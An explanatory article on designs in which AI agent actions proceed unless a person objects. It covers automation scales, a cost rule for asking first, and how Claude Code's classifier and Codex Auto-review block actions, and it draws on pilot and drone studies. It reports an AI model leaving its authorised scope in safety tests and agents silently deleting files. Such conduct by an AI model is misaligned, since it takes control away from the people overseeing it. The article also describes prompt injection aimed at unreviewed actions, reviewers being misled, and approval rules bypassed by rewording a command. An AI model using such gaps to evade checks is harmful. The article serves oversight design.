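# Human override of AI actions that proceed unless a person objects

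## What it means for an AI action to proceed by default

An AI action proceeds by default when the system carries it out unless a person objects. For example, a programmer might ask a coding agent, a program built on a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands on the programmer's computer, to free some disk space. The agent finds a folder of 400 files that look like leftovers from old builds. In an approval-first design, it displays the delete command and waits for the programmer to approve it. In a default-to-proceed design, it displays the command with a note that it will run in 30 seconds, so the files are deleted even if the programmer is away at lunch. Some agents run the command without a countdown, and the programmer finds out afterward from a log or a missing file. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, count the silent editing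 or deletion of files among the risks of current agents.

Both designs let the programmer say no, and they differ only when nobody answers. The difference matters now because in 2026 widely used agents made proceeding by default their starting setting. New sessions of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, have started in this setting on the Pro, Max and Team plans since 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company has since announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

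### The parts of a default-to-proceed step

A full default-to-proceed step has eight parts, starting with a proposal. The agent chooses a specific action, such as running a particular command on 400 files in a particular folder. The details matter because a person can object only to what the proposal contains. A programmer can compare a command with a path and a file count to what is in the folder, but has almost nothing to check if the proposal is just "Clean up old builds."

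The next element is the notice, which tells the person what is about to happen. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2003 human factors design standard, calls for an automated system to keep its user informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output. Intent matters most here, because a notice about output comes too late for the person to prevent anything. The standard describes automation with poor feedback as "silent" and warns that its behaviour may surprise users.

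The objection window opens with the notice and closes when nobody can prevent the action any more. It may be shorter than the countdown on the screen. If the agent sends the delete command to a remote server after 20 seconds and cannot recall it, the person has only 20 seconds to object, even if the countdown lasts 30. The window may also be longer, if the system can still cancel the command after the countdown ends. A designer has to choose whether the clock starts when the system sends the notice or when the person sees it, which could be an hour later if the person is at lunch.

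During the window, the person may approve the action, refuse it, change it (for example, to delete only files older than a year), or not answer. If they don't answer, the timeout rule determines whether the system proceeds, rejects the action, holds it until someone is available, or escalates it to another person. This rule makes a design approval-first or default-to-proceed. Software that runs a deletion command after a minute without a click is default-to-proceed, even if its "yes" and "no" buttons look like a request for approval, because clicking "yes" only makes the deletion happen sooner.

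Execution comes next and may take an instant, as with sending an e-mail, or several minutes, as with deleting files one by one over a slow connection. After it comes the period for undoing, in which someone can still restore the earlier state. An agent that moves the 400 files to a trash folder for 30 days gives the programmer a month to restore them, whereas erasing them leaves no time unless a backup exists. The objection window and the period for undoing can partly substitute for each other, so a designer who cannot offer a long window may be able to offer a long period for undoing instead.

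The last part is a record of what the agent proposed, when the notice went out, who answered and how, which timeout rule applied, and what the command did. Without those entries, someone investigating the lost files a month later cannot tell whether the programmer approved the deletion or nobody saw it.

Few products have all eight parts. An agent that runs its commands immediately gives no notice or objection window beforehand, so human override depends on the stop button, the undo period and the record.

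### Objecting before, during and after

Mitchell and colleagues define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. People can do these things at different times, and the effect of an objection depends on when they raise it.

An objection before execution leaves the files where they are, and the agent loses only some time. An objection during execution leaves a partial result. If the programmer presses stop after the 150th file, 250 files remain, and the folder is in a state that neither the programmer nor the agent planned. This hardly matters for old build files, but a half-finished transfer of customer records between two databases can be worse than either finishing the transfer or never starting it. An objection after execution comes too late to prevent the action, so it is useful only if somebody can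 reverse it.

Early objections can be hard to justify. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods studied a proposed form of air traffic control in which aircraft would choose their own routes and the controller would step in only when something went wrong. They found that controllers faced a double bind. If they intervened early, they had little evidence to justify taking authority back from the pilots. If they waited for better evidence, they had to take over in the middle of a deteriorating situation. The programmer is in a similar position on a smaller scale. Before the deletion, the programmer has only a command to judge. The best evidence that the files mattered comes after they are gone, when a program no longer runs.

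### Override, opt-out and withdrawal

People use the word "object" for three acts with different effects. One is an override, in which the programmer blocks, stops, changes or reverses one particular action by the agent, such as deleting a folder. An override doesn't affect later actions, so an agent stopped from deleting one folder may well propose deleting another. The FAA standard refers to this kind of act when it says automation should allow manual override.

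An opt-out exempts a person, or a whole class of actions, from default-to-proceed. The programmer might change a setting so that the agent needs approval for every deletion but can still edit files freely. Someone else can also opt out on the user's behalf. Anthropic, for instance, lets administrators turn off default-to-proceed for an entire organisation.

Withdrawal ends a permission that the person gave earlier. Suppose the programmer wrote a standing permission, a rule that lets the agent run any Python command without asking. Deleting that rule is a withdrawal. It affects only future commands, so it does not stop a command that is already running or restore what an earlier one erased.

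The difference between opting out and withdrawing matters in Claude Code. Its default mode ignores standing permissions as broad as the Python rule, because they would let commands skip the automated check. But those permissions stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A programmer who opts out of the default mode hoping to be asked more often may therefore find that Python commands run without asking until they also withdraw the old rule.

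### The Sheridan and Verplank scale

Engineers included default-to-proceed in scales of automation long before language models existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and it is the origin of a widely used scale with ten levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a later version in 2000. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) lists the ten levels in an adaptation of that version, paraphrased below.

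| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Deciding whether to follow it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Saying yes or no |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion after a limited time for a veto | Vetoing within that time |
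| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Reacting afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects to do so | Reacting if informed |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts | Nothing |

On this scale, a system that needs a person's approval before acting is at level 5, and one that acts unless a person objects within a set time is at level 6. Moving from level 5 to level 6 means that the action goes ahead, rather than being blocked, if the person says nothing. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) gives a shorter list of nine levels, omitting the one at which the computer chooses whether to inform anyone, but still places approval at level 5 and the time-limited veto at level 6.

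Level 7 best describes an agent that runs commands immediately and then prints what it did. The fit is imperfect because a programmer watching the screen can interrupt a long command, and none of the ten levels includes interruption.

The 2000 version also divided a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each function can have its own level of automation, so a single number is an imprecise description of an agent's level. The coding agent may search the disk, judge which files are stale and choose to delete them without human involvement, yet still need a person's approval before it deletes anything. When actions proceed by default, the level of the fourth function matters most, but a person who took no part in the other three has less information for deciding whether to object when the notice arrives.

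*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the scale "mind-limiting" because it runs in a single line from human control to computer control, so every gain in automation looks like a loss of human control. The paper proposes two separate dimensions and argues that designers should aim high on both. The objection has force here, because systems at the same level can differ greatly in how much control they give a person. One level 6 system might allow five seconds for a veto and then permanently erase the files, while another allows an hour and keeps a copy for a month. The programmer has far more control over the second. Dekker and Woods also object that the scale gives no guidance on how a person should decide whether and when to step in. The scale does mark the point at which a missing answer begins to authorise an action, but choosing level 6 leaves nearly all of the design undecided.

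### Management by consent and management by exception

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call the two designs management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, the automation cannot act until the person explicitly agrees. The Airbus A320, an early cockpit example, does not start a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot takes an enabling action. Under management by exception, the automation can start actions on its own, and the person steps in to stop or change them.

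*Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences* reports a survey of 206 airline pilots, who strongly favoured management by consent and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high, or the task was less critical. Questionnaire answers don't show how well pilots catch errors under either arrangement. High workload is also an awkward reason for choosing management by exception, since busy pilots have the least attention to spare for an action that needs a veto.

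The phrase came from business management. Dekker and Woods trace it to writers such as Frederick Taylor, who recommended in 1911 that a manager receive only condensed reports, with the unusually good and unusually bad results already pointed out by an assistant. In the mid-1970s, engineers applied the idea to machines, with the computer in the assistant's place. Although the name is the same, the programmer with a 30-second countdown has a harder job than Taylor's manager, because the programmer has to find the exceptions.

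Dekker and Woods also distinguish an exception from an anomaly. An anomaly is a departure from what people expect in the process itself, such as a disk filling up. An exception is a judgement that whoever is in charge of the problem is handling it badly, or soon will be. If the agent responds to the full disk by clearing old build files, there is no reason to object, but if it deletes the only copy of a dataset, there is an exception. A simple threshold alarm can detect the full disk, but someone has to know what the files are for to recognise the bad response.

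In some current agents, an automated reviewer has the first chance to object. This reviewer is a model or classifier that checks each action in place of a person and can block it. Anthropic uses one in Claude Code's default mode. It resembles Taylor's assistant but can also refuse an action. When the reviewer blocks a command, the agent looks for another way or asks the programmer. When the reviewer allows a command, the agent runs it without asking the programmer or showing a countdown, and the programmer can only interrupt it while it runs or try to undo it later. In this design, software rather than a person has the chance to object beforehand.

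### Override rate and detection rate

People easily confuse two measures used to judge these designs. The override rate is the share of all actions that people override. The detection rate is the share of wrong actions that people stop.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a month, 20 of them wrong. A programmer stops 30 actions, of which 12 are wrong. The override rate is 30 out of 1,000, or 3 per cent, and the detection rate is 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. A colleague using the same agent also stops 30 actions, all harmless. The colleague's override rate is also 3 per cent, but the detection rate is zero. A perfect supervisor would stop only the 20 wrong actions, for an override rate of 2 per cent, lower than either programmer's.

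A low override rate may therefore mean that the agent rarely errs, or that nobody is checking its actions. The detection rate separates these cases, but it is harder to obtain because an ordinary log shows which actions people stopped but not which of the remaining 970 they should have stopped. To learn that, somebody has to review the actions afterwards or plant known errors among them.

Reversing an action after it has proceeded counts as an override but not as a detection. Eight wrong actions got past the first programmer. If the programmer later notices three of them and restores the files, the override rate rises to 3.3 per cent. The detection rate stays at 60 per cent because the programmer did not stop those three actions.

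## Deciding which actions may proceed without approval

For each class of action, a designer has to choose whether the agent asks first or goes ahead unless someone objects. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) showed how to make a similar choice using probabilities. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the e-mail a user had open and estimated how likely the user was to want a meeting scheduled. LookOut could fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

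### Probability thresholds for acting and asking

LookOut's estimate came from a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. The estimate alone isn't enough to decide what to do, because some mistakes are worse than others. An unwanted calendar window distracts the user, while a missed offer leaves the user to make the appointment by hand. Horvitz therefore gave each outcome a utility, a value between 0 and 1. The table shows invented utilities for LookOut's three options.

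| Option | User wants the appointment | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The expected utility of an option is the average of its two values, weighted by how likely each case is. If the user is 50 per cent likely to want the appointment, acting scores 0.50, asking 0.75 and doing nothing 0.65, so the program should ask. With these values, doing nothing is best when the probability is below about 33 per cent, asking is best between about 33 and 78 per cent, and acting is best above that.

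LookOut's thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. The threshold for acting should be higher when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted window then does more harm, and lower when the user is in a hurry and would lose more from a missed offer of help. Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

LookOut could also take a smaller step when it was unsure. If it couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommended doing less but doing it correctly, because users then spend less effort undoing mistakes.

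### A rule for asking or proceeding

LookOut can resolve its uncertainty by asking, because people generally know whether they want a meeting. But a programmer asked to approve a command that deletes 400 files may approve it even though it is wrong. A rule for when agents need approval therefore has to account for how often people catch a wrong action under each design.

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, and L the loss if it takes effect and nobody repairs anything. If people can undo a share r of the loss, L × (1 − r) remains. Under approval-first, people stop a share dA of wrong actions, so a share 1 − dA still gets through. Asking also costs cA in attention every time, whether the action is right or wrong. The expected cost of one action is then:

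cA + p × L × (1 − r) × (1 − dA)

Under default-to-proceed, people stop a share dV of wrong actions and spend cV in attention, so the expected cost is:

cV + p × L × (1 − r) × (1 − dV)

Asking is cheaper when the first sum is smaller than the second, which simplifies to:

p × L × (1 − r) × (dA − dV) > cA − cV

The left side is the extra loss that asking prevents, and the right side is the extra attention it takes. A large possible loss is not enough to justify a question. If people catch no more wrong actions when the agent asks than when it only notifies them, dA − dV is zero, and asking takes more attention without preventing any extra loss.

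Suppose that 1 in 500 of an agent's deletions is wrong (p = 0.002) and that a wrong one costs $5,000. People stop 13.6 per cent of wrong deletions if the agent asks first and 5 per cent if it proceeds unless they object. Answering each question takes 50 cents' worth of attention, and a notice takes none.

| Expected cost per action | Approval-first | Default-to-proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | $0.50 | $0.00 |
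| Remaining loss, nothing recoverable | $8.64 | $9.50 |
| Total, nothing recoverable | $9.14 | $9.50 |
| Remaining loss, 80 per cent recoverable | $1.73 | $1.90 |
| Total, 80 per cent recoverable | $2.23 | $1.90 |

If an action can't be undone, asking for approval costs 36 cents less than proceeding. If people can recover 80 per cent of the loss, proceeding costs 33 cents less than asking. The two options cost the same when about 42 per cent of the loss is recoverable.

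Only the 13.6 per cent is a measurement, from an Anthropic experiment with paid testers. The other numbers are invented, including the 5 per cent for default-to-proceed. Setting cV to zero favours proceeding, since reading notices takes attention too. Real figures could favour either option, but the example shows which quantities matter. Even with 80 per cent of the loss recoverable, asking would be worthwhile if people stopped more than 30 per cent of wrong actions. A designer can therefore change the result by making the approval screen clearer as well as by improving undo.

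r has to reflect what people will actually recover. A trash folder that keeps files for 30 days doesn't help a programmer who first needs them on day 40.

A designer can estimate p by reviewing a sample of past actions, or ask a language model to estimate it for each new one. The model should not be told how bad each kind of error would be before it gives its estimate. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) had language models review code changes and report the probability that each would fail. They kept the evidence the same but changed the instructions so that accepting a bad change counted as ten times as bad as rejecting a good one. The reported probabilities moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, and every reviewer's decisions were worse than rejecting every change. All four reviewers did better when the researchers took probabilities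 from a prompt that treated the two errors as equally bad, then applied the ten-to-one rule afterwards. An agent could separate the steps in the same way, with a model estimating p and ordinary code then applying L and the rest of the rule.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule combines all losses in L, regardless of who bears them. If an agent e-mails customer records to the wrong address, the customers suffer much of the harm, while the programmer saves attention worth 50 cents. A designer who counts only the operator's losses will let too many such actions proceed. Including the customers' losses in L corrects this error, but the customers still have no say in whether to take the risk.

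Expected cost also doesn't distinguish rare catastrophes from small, more frequent losses. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million and a 1-in-500 chance of losing $5,000 both have an expected loss of $10, so the rule treats them the same. Yet a small company could survive the smaller loss many times and the larger one not even once. The probability of a rare error is also much harder to estimate, because a log of 100,000 actions will probably contain no example of a one-in-a-million error. A fixed prohibition makes more sense for such actions than a calculation based on a guess.

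Past error rates are a poor guide to future errors when someone is trying to cause them. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page can aim for whichever actions the agent takes without review, so a class of actions with a good record may become a target.

People also refuse some correct actions. If they refuse 1 per cent of them when the agent asks, and each refusal wastes $20 of work, asking costs about 20 cents more on average, and its advantage in the no-undo example falls from 36 cents to 16. The designer should also include the time spent waiting in cA, such as the two hours lost when an agent asks at noon and gets its answer at two.

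Finally, the rule applies to each action separately. If people pay less attention as approval requests accumulate, dA depends on how many other actions also need approval. Requiring approval for harmless actions can then make people worse at catching mistakes in dangerous ones.

### How Claude Code sorts actions

An action's name is a poor guide to L or r. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a single mouse click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. A shell command is often easier to audit than a click but usually carries more direct authority over files and networks. An agent therefore has to consider what the action would affect and whether anyone could reverse it.

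Claude Code's default setting, which Anthropic calls auto mode, checks each action in a fixed order, according to Anthropic's documentation of the permission modes. The program first applies the user's rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require the user's approval. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in its working folder, with some exceptions, such as the program's own configuration. Nearly everything else goes to the automated reviewer, a classifier meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment.

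By default, the classifier blocks the agent from mass-deleting cloud storage, changing a live production system, or irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. It allows the agent to install software the project already lists as a requirement and to upload code to the repository it is working in. These defaults roughly follow L and r, though Anthropic sets them as written rules rather than numerical values.

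Whether an action may proceed without approval can depend on its context. Anthropic notes that the same upload may be routine when it goes to a team's private repository but a leak when it goes to a public one, so the classifier checks the destination. Claude Code also checks for unsaved work before running a command that could discard it.

A user can override most blocks by clearly describing the exact action the agent should take. Anthropic calls the rules behind these blocks soft denies. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise it to overwrite a shared branch's history, but telling it to overwrite the history of a named branch does. An approval normally covers one action, so the classifier will block the next similar one.

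Hard denies block an action even when the user explicitly requests it. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, meaning sending code or secrets to an outside destination without authority. To do this anyway, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Fixed prohibitions like this suit rare, severe losses and harm to outsiders, but this one covers little by default. Mass deletion, for example, remains a soft deny. Organisations can add hard denies, but Anthropic warns that a new list replaces the built-in rule unless the administrator explicitly includes the defaults.

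When Claude Code blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, it returns to manual approval, and auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the action in question. Users cannot change either limit. In an automated run with nobody to ask, the blocked action does not happen and the agent continues with other work.

Users can add a rule that always requires their approval for certain actions. The rule matches the command's text, so an agent that writes the same upload command slightly differently gets past it. For a stricter check, Anthropic suggests a script that inspects the full command. It still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

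### How Auto-review in Codex differs

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sorts actions mainly by where they take effect. It works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. Actions within those limits proceed without review. The agent must request approval to go beyond them, and in OpenAI's May 2026 documentation the user answers these requests by default. An optional setting, Auto-review, has a second agent answer them instead.

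According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewing agent aims to block actions that send private data to untrusted destinations, search for passwords and other credentials, broadly weaken security, or carry a significant risk of irreversible damage. Claude Code's classifier has much the same aims but reviews a different set of actions. Codex's reviewer does not check actions that stay inside the sandbox, even harmful ones such as deleting a project's only copy of a dataset from a folder the agent may edit. How well the review works therefore depends on where the user sets the sandbox's boundary.

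*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of Auto-review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three. These counts indicate how much attention Auto-review saves, but not how many of the 713 approvals were correct.

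Trębacz and colleagues separately tested the reviewer's accuracy on synthetic cases in which an agent was overeager, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible. The reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of them. If it also stopped nine in ten wrong actions in real work, p in the earlier example would fall from 0.002 to about 0.0002 among approved actions. Without undo, asking the programmer about an approved action would then prevent about 9 cents of expected loss but take 50 cents of attention. A question is more likely to be worth asking about actions the reviewer denies, because wrong actions are much more common among them. But real cases may be harder than synthetic ones, and in its own attack tests OpenAI found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

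The two reviewers also work from different evidence. Codex's reviewer can see the results of the agent's earlier commands and run read-only checks. When Claude Code sends its own requests to the classifier, it removes command results and file contents so that hostile text in a file cannot directly influence the verdict. But this also removes useful evidence. If a command's output shows that a repository is public, that information doesn't reach the classifier. A designer has to decide whether missing or manipulated evidence is the greater danger.

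Codex stops sooner than Claude Code after repeated denials. It ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can still refuse it.

OpenAI's own engineers use a simpler system for network access. OpenAI lets Codex reach expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. As with LookOut, questions are reserved for uncertain cases.

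### What developers ask of the model itself

A reviewer can judge only the actions an agent proposes. By then, the agent has decided how to interpret the task and whether to ask about anything unclear. Developers publish rules for those decisions too.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, said that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It said Claude should reduce this delay by finding a way to put the question to someone, or by making its choices clear and reversible while it keeps working. It also said Claude should be especially cautious before destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worthwhile. This is close to the rule above, under which asking is worthwhile when L is large and r is small.

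OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, puts more weight on scope. Its 2025 text required the model to work within an agreed scope of autonomy, which can cover the subgoals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop for approval. The model should also keep side effects small and prefer reversible steps.

Anthropic states that auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. This saves the user's attention, but the user may first learn of a misunderstanding from Claude's actions. A user can set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will block matching actions. In a long session, though, the program may shorten the conversation and drop the message that set the limit, so Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule.

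A written rule about scope also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Default-to-proceed relies on models staying within scope, because any overreach takes effect unless someone or something stops it. In the example with 80 per cent of the loss recoverable, proceeding was cheaper than asking by 33 cents. If overreach tripled the share of wrong actions from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent, asking would become slightly cheaper, at $5.68 against $5.70 for proceeding.

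## What experiments with pilots and drone operators found about vetoes

Long before coding agents existed, researchers used simulators to study whether pilots and drone operators stop more wrong actions when a system needs their approval to act than when it notifies them and proceeds unless they object. The researchers did not settle which design catches more errors, but they learned much about how each fails.

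### Approval compared with a veto

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper made the most direct comparison in 2002. One person supervised up to four simulated vehicles on a mission to find targets, using manual control, an approval-first system or a default-to-proceed system. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports that approval-first had clear performance advantages over both alternatives.

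A follow-up in 2004 found no such difference, as Cummings and Mitchell note in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. They also criticise both experiments for applying one level of automation to the whole job. Flying a vehicle, choosing its route and managing its payload are separate tasks. Approval may help with one and hinder another, so a designer can't tell from the overall result which approvals were useful.

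### Four drones and a 30-second veto

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) compared four designs that handled flying and navigation in the same way and differed only in the help they gave with scheduling and firing. Three people used each design, and nine of the 12 participants were serving or trainee officers. Each participant supervised four simulated drones, with 19 targets to destroy in 30 minutes. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, everyone completed two sessions, one with seven unexpected changes to the mission and one with 13.

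| Design | What the computer did | If the operator did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule in a table | The drone did not fire |
| Passive | Drew the schedule as a timeline | The drone did not fire |
| Active | Drew the timeline, flagged busy periods and suggested schedule changes | The drone did not fire |
| Super active | Drew the timeline, then armed and fired by itself | The drone fired after up to 30 seconds' notice |

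In the super active condition, the computer fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. None of the other three conditions was strictly approval-first, because the computer never proposed a shot for the operator to approve. The experiment therefore compared a veto with firing by hand.

Default-to-proceed had the best overall score, and its drones spent the least time waiting for their operator. But its lead in the score was statistically significant only over the active design in the busier session. Operators with the active design did badly because the computer's warnings about busy periods led them to keep asking for later strike times, and they neglected the next few minutes while they rearranged the distant schedule. This problem was unrelated to firing.

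The researchers also counted strikes on targets that new orders had told the operators to spare. In real operations such errors can kill friendly forces, as they did with the Patriot air-defence system. Although each new order arrived as a red message with a sound, the 12 operators destroyed eight of these targets, one in the quieter session and seven in the busier one. Each operator nominally had five chances to make this mistake, or about 60 in all, so the error rate was roughly 13 per cent.

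The report's detailed results give little support to its executive summary, which links these errors to default-to-proceed. Operators using the manual design, who fired by hand, made the most errors, followed by those using default-to-proceed, with fewer in the passive and active groups. The differences were far from significant (p = 0.878). Chance alone would produce differences at least this large in about 88 per cent of such experiments. With eight errors among 12 people, one or two more in any group could have changed the order.

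The scoring also affected the result. A wrong strike lost the operator 45 points, the value of an average target, so destroying one wrong target and one extra correct one left the score unchanged. Anyone who considers a wrong strike many times worse than a missed target could rank the designs differently. Cummings and Mitchell took this view. Despite the high score of default-to-proceed, they advised that it may not be feasible for releasing weapons and considered it more suitable for reconnaissance.

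The researchers suspected automation bias, a tendency not to look for evidence against what a computer is about to do. Operators whose system acted unless they objected readily changed routes, which they regarded as their own job, but seemed reluctant to interfere with firing, which they had come to regard as the computer's job. The explanation is plausible, but there were too few errors to establish it.

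The same operators did correctly cancel arming or firing 13 times, but they used the veto box for only five of these. For the other eight, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps but dealt with the cause. Judging the design only by clicks on the veto box would therefore miss more than half of the successful objections.

### How much attention a veto saves

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan measured operators' spare attention by timing how quickly they answered questions in a chat window. Those using default-to-proceed took about as long as those doing everything by hand, even though they didn't have to carry out every action themselves, and longer than the passive and active groups. The researchers attributed this to people having to work harder to keep track of what the drones were doing when they did not fire the weapons themselves. Default-to-proceed can therefore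 require substantial attention, cV in the earlier rule, even when nobody has to click anything.

Operators using default-to-proceed also seemed to understand the current situation better than the others, but they were no better at predicting what would happen next. A veto depends on prediction because the action has not happened yet. The advantage in understanding is also uncertain. The 2005 report bases it on observers' ratings, which depended partly on how long drones idled at targets. Drones that fire by themselves idle less, regardless of how well their operator understands the situation. Cummings and Mitchell's paper gives the same statistical results but attributes them to the chat questions.

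Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, used the same simulation to estimate how many drones one person can handle. An older formula used two quantities: the time a drone can run unattended (NT) and the time a person then needs to deal with it (IT). They added the time the drone waits before the person gets to it (WT):

drones per person = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

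Suppose a drone runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention. One person can handle ten such drones if none of them has to wait, but only seven if each waits 30 seconds each time before the person notices.

In the simulation, waiting reduced the estimate by 36 per cent even under default-to-proceed, because operators didn't realise that a drone needed them. Across all four designs in the 2005 experiment, this failure to notice accounted for 63 per cent of waiting time in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. Automation can shorten the time a person spends giving instructions, but it doesn't ensure that the person notices when instructions are needed. A programmer who runs ten agents at once could have the same trouble spotting the one that has gone wrong.

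### Pilots who consented to errors

The airline pilots in the survey described earlier wanted approval-first mainly to keep control, yet 78 per cent of them said automation had surprised them. Olson and Sarter, who ran the survey, then tested in a simulator whether requiring pilots' consent gives them control.

For *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001), Olson and Sarter had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The automation needed the pilots' consent to act, and each descent contained a different conflict that should have made them refuse or step in. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. Even professionals, then, can have a poor detection rate when the automation needs their approval. The experiment can't show which design is better, because it had no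 group in which the automation proceeded unless the pilot objected.

*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) divides these conflicts into two kinds. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong, as when a pilot is told to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is acceptable but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot doesn't expect or want. Pilots did particularly badly with implementation conflicts and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

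A runway change shows how this happens. When a pilot entered a new landing runway, some flight computers also deleted every altitude restriction programmed for the descent. That makes sense if the aircraft will land from the opposite direction, but not if it is moving to a parallel runway. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, Olson (2001) explains that pilots of highly automated aircraft check the instruments that should confirm what they expect. A pilot who expects only the runway to change checks the runway, sees that it is correct, and has no reason to check the altitudes.

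People can miss an error even when the information they need is on the screen. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. In another study, from 1999, automation loaded air traffic control's instructions into the flight computer. This saved the pilots typing, but they knew less about the state of their aircraft and were less likely to notice an order to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft climbed instead, some of their interventions were late or addressed the wrong problem, such as an autopilot they presumed was faulty.

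A programmer can make the same mistake when an agent asks for approval to run a command that clears old build files. The programmer checks that the command names the build folder, which it does, but that check won't reveal whether the command also follows a link to another folder and deletes the datasets there. The programmer is more likely to notice this if the approval screen lists everything the command will delete than if it repeats the request.

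### Deciding when and how far to intervene

A person who suspects an error may still not know what to do about it. Dekker and Woods asked four air traffic controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot to work through imagined incidents under the proposed free-routing rules, and found the controllers' double bind between intervening early and intervening late. In one, two streams of traffic were about to cross when an aircraft that had just announced a climb lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude.

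The group couldn't establish how high the silent aircraft was or where it would land. One controller wanted to take charge of all incoming traffic, but others objected that this would cause a scramble. If every pilot had to announce each manoeuvre, the messages would overwhelm the controllers. Taking control of only the nearest aircraft would leave some pilots under orders and others choosing their own paths in the same airspace. A general warning would help little because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. The group never agreed on a plan and ended by considering whether to leave the problem to the pilots.

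Controllers had to decide when to intervene, how many aircraft to include and how much authority to take from each, and every choice affected the others. A controller who intervenes early has to include many aircraft, because nobody knows yet which ones are in danger, while one who intervenes late has time to give detailed orders to only a few. Someone supervising a coding agent may likewise have to pause the entire job at the first sign of trouble, because it isn't yet clear which command is wrong.

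The exercise used static radar pictures and had no time limit, so Dekker and Woods could not measure how quickly or accurately controllers would act. But the disagreement is more telling because extra time to think did not resolve it. Dekker and Woods also doubted that experience would help. A near miss makes people intervene earlier, but intervening early removes the evidence of whether it was necessary. After enough apparently needless interventions, people may drift back to waiting longer, until another near miss occurs.

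An alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold usually goes off too early or too late. Dekker and Woods recommended that automation show continuously how much difficulty it is having, so a person can look into the problem before taking over. A coding agent could do this by reporting that a command has failed three times and that its next attempt needs wider access.

Stopping an action is also easier than changing it. Olson cites a study of pilots in computerised cockpits in which more than 75 per cent of the reported problems with overriding automation involved reprogramming it rather than taking manual control. A user may still struggle to redirect an agent that has a good stop button.

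### How errors get through each design

Default-to-proceed saves effort because most actions are correct and need no response. The agent in the earlier example performs 1,000 actions in a month, 20 of them wrong. Under approval-first, the programmer has to answer 1,000 questions, and the correct answer to 980 of them is "yes". Under default-to-proceed, the programmer might examine only the 100 notices that look suspicious. If those notices include 12 of the wrong actions, the other eight take effect unexamined.

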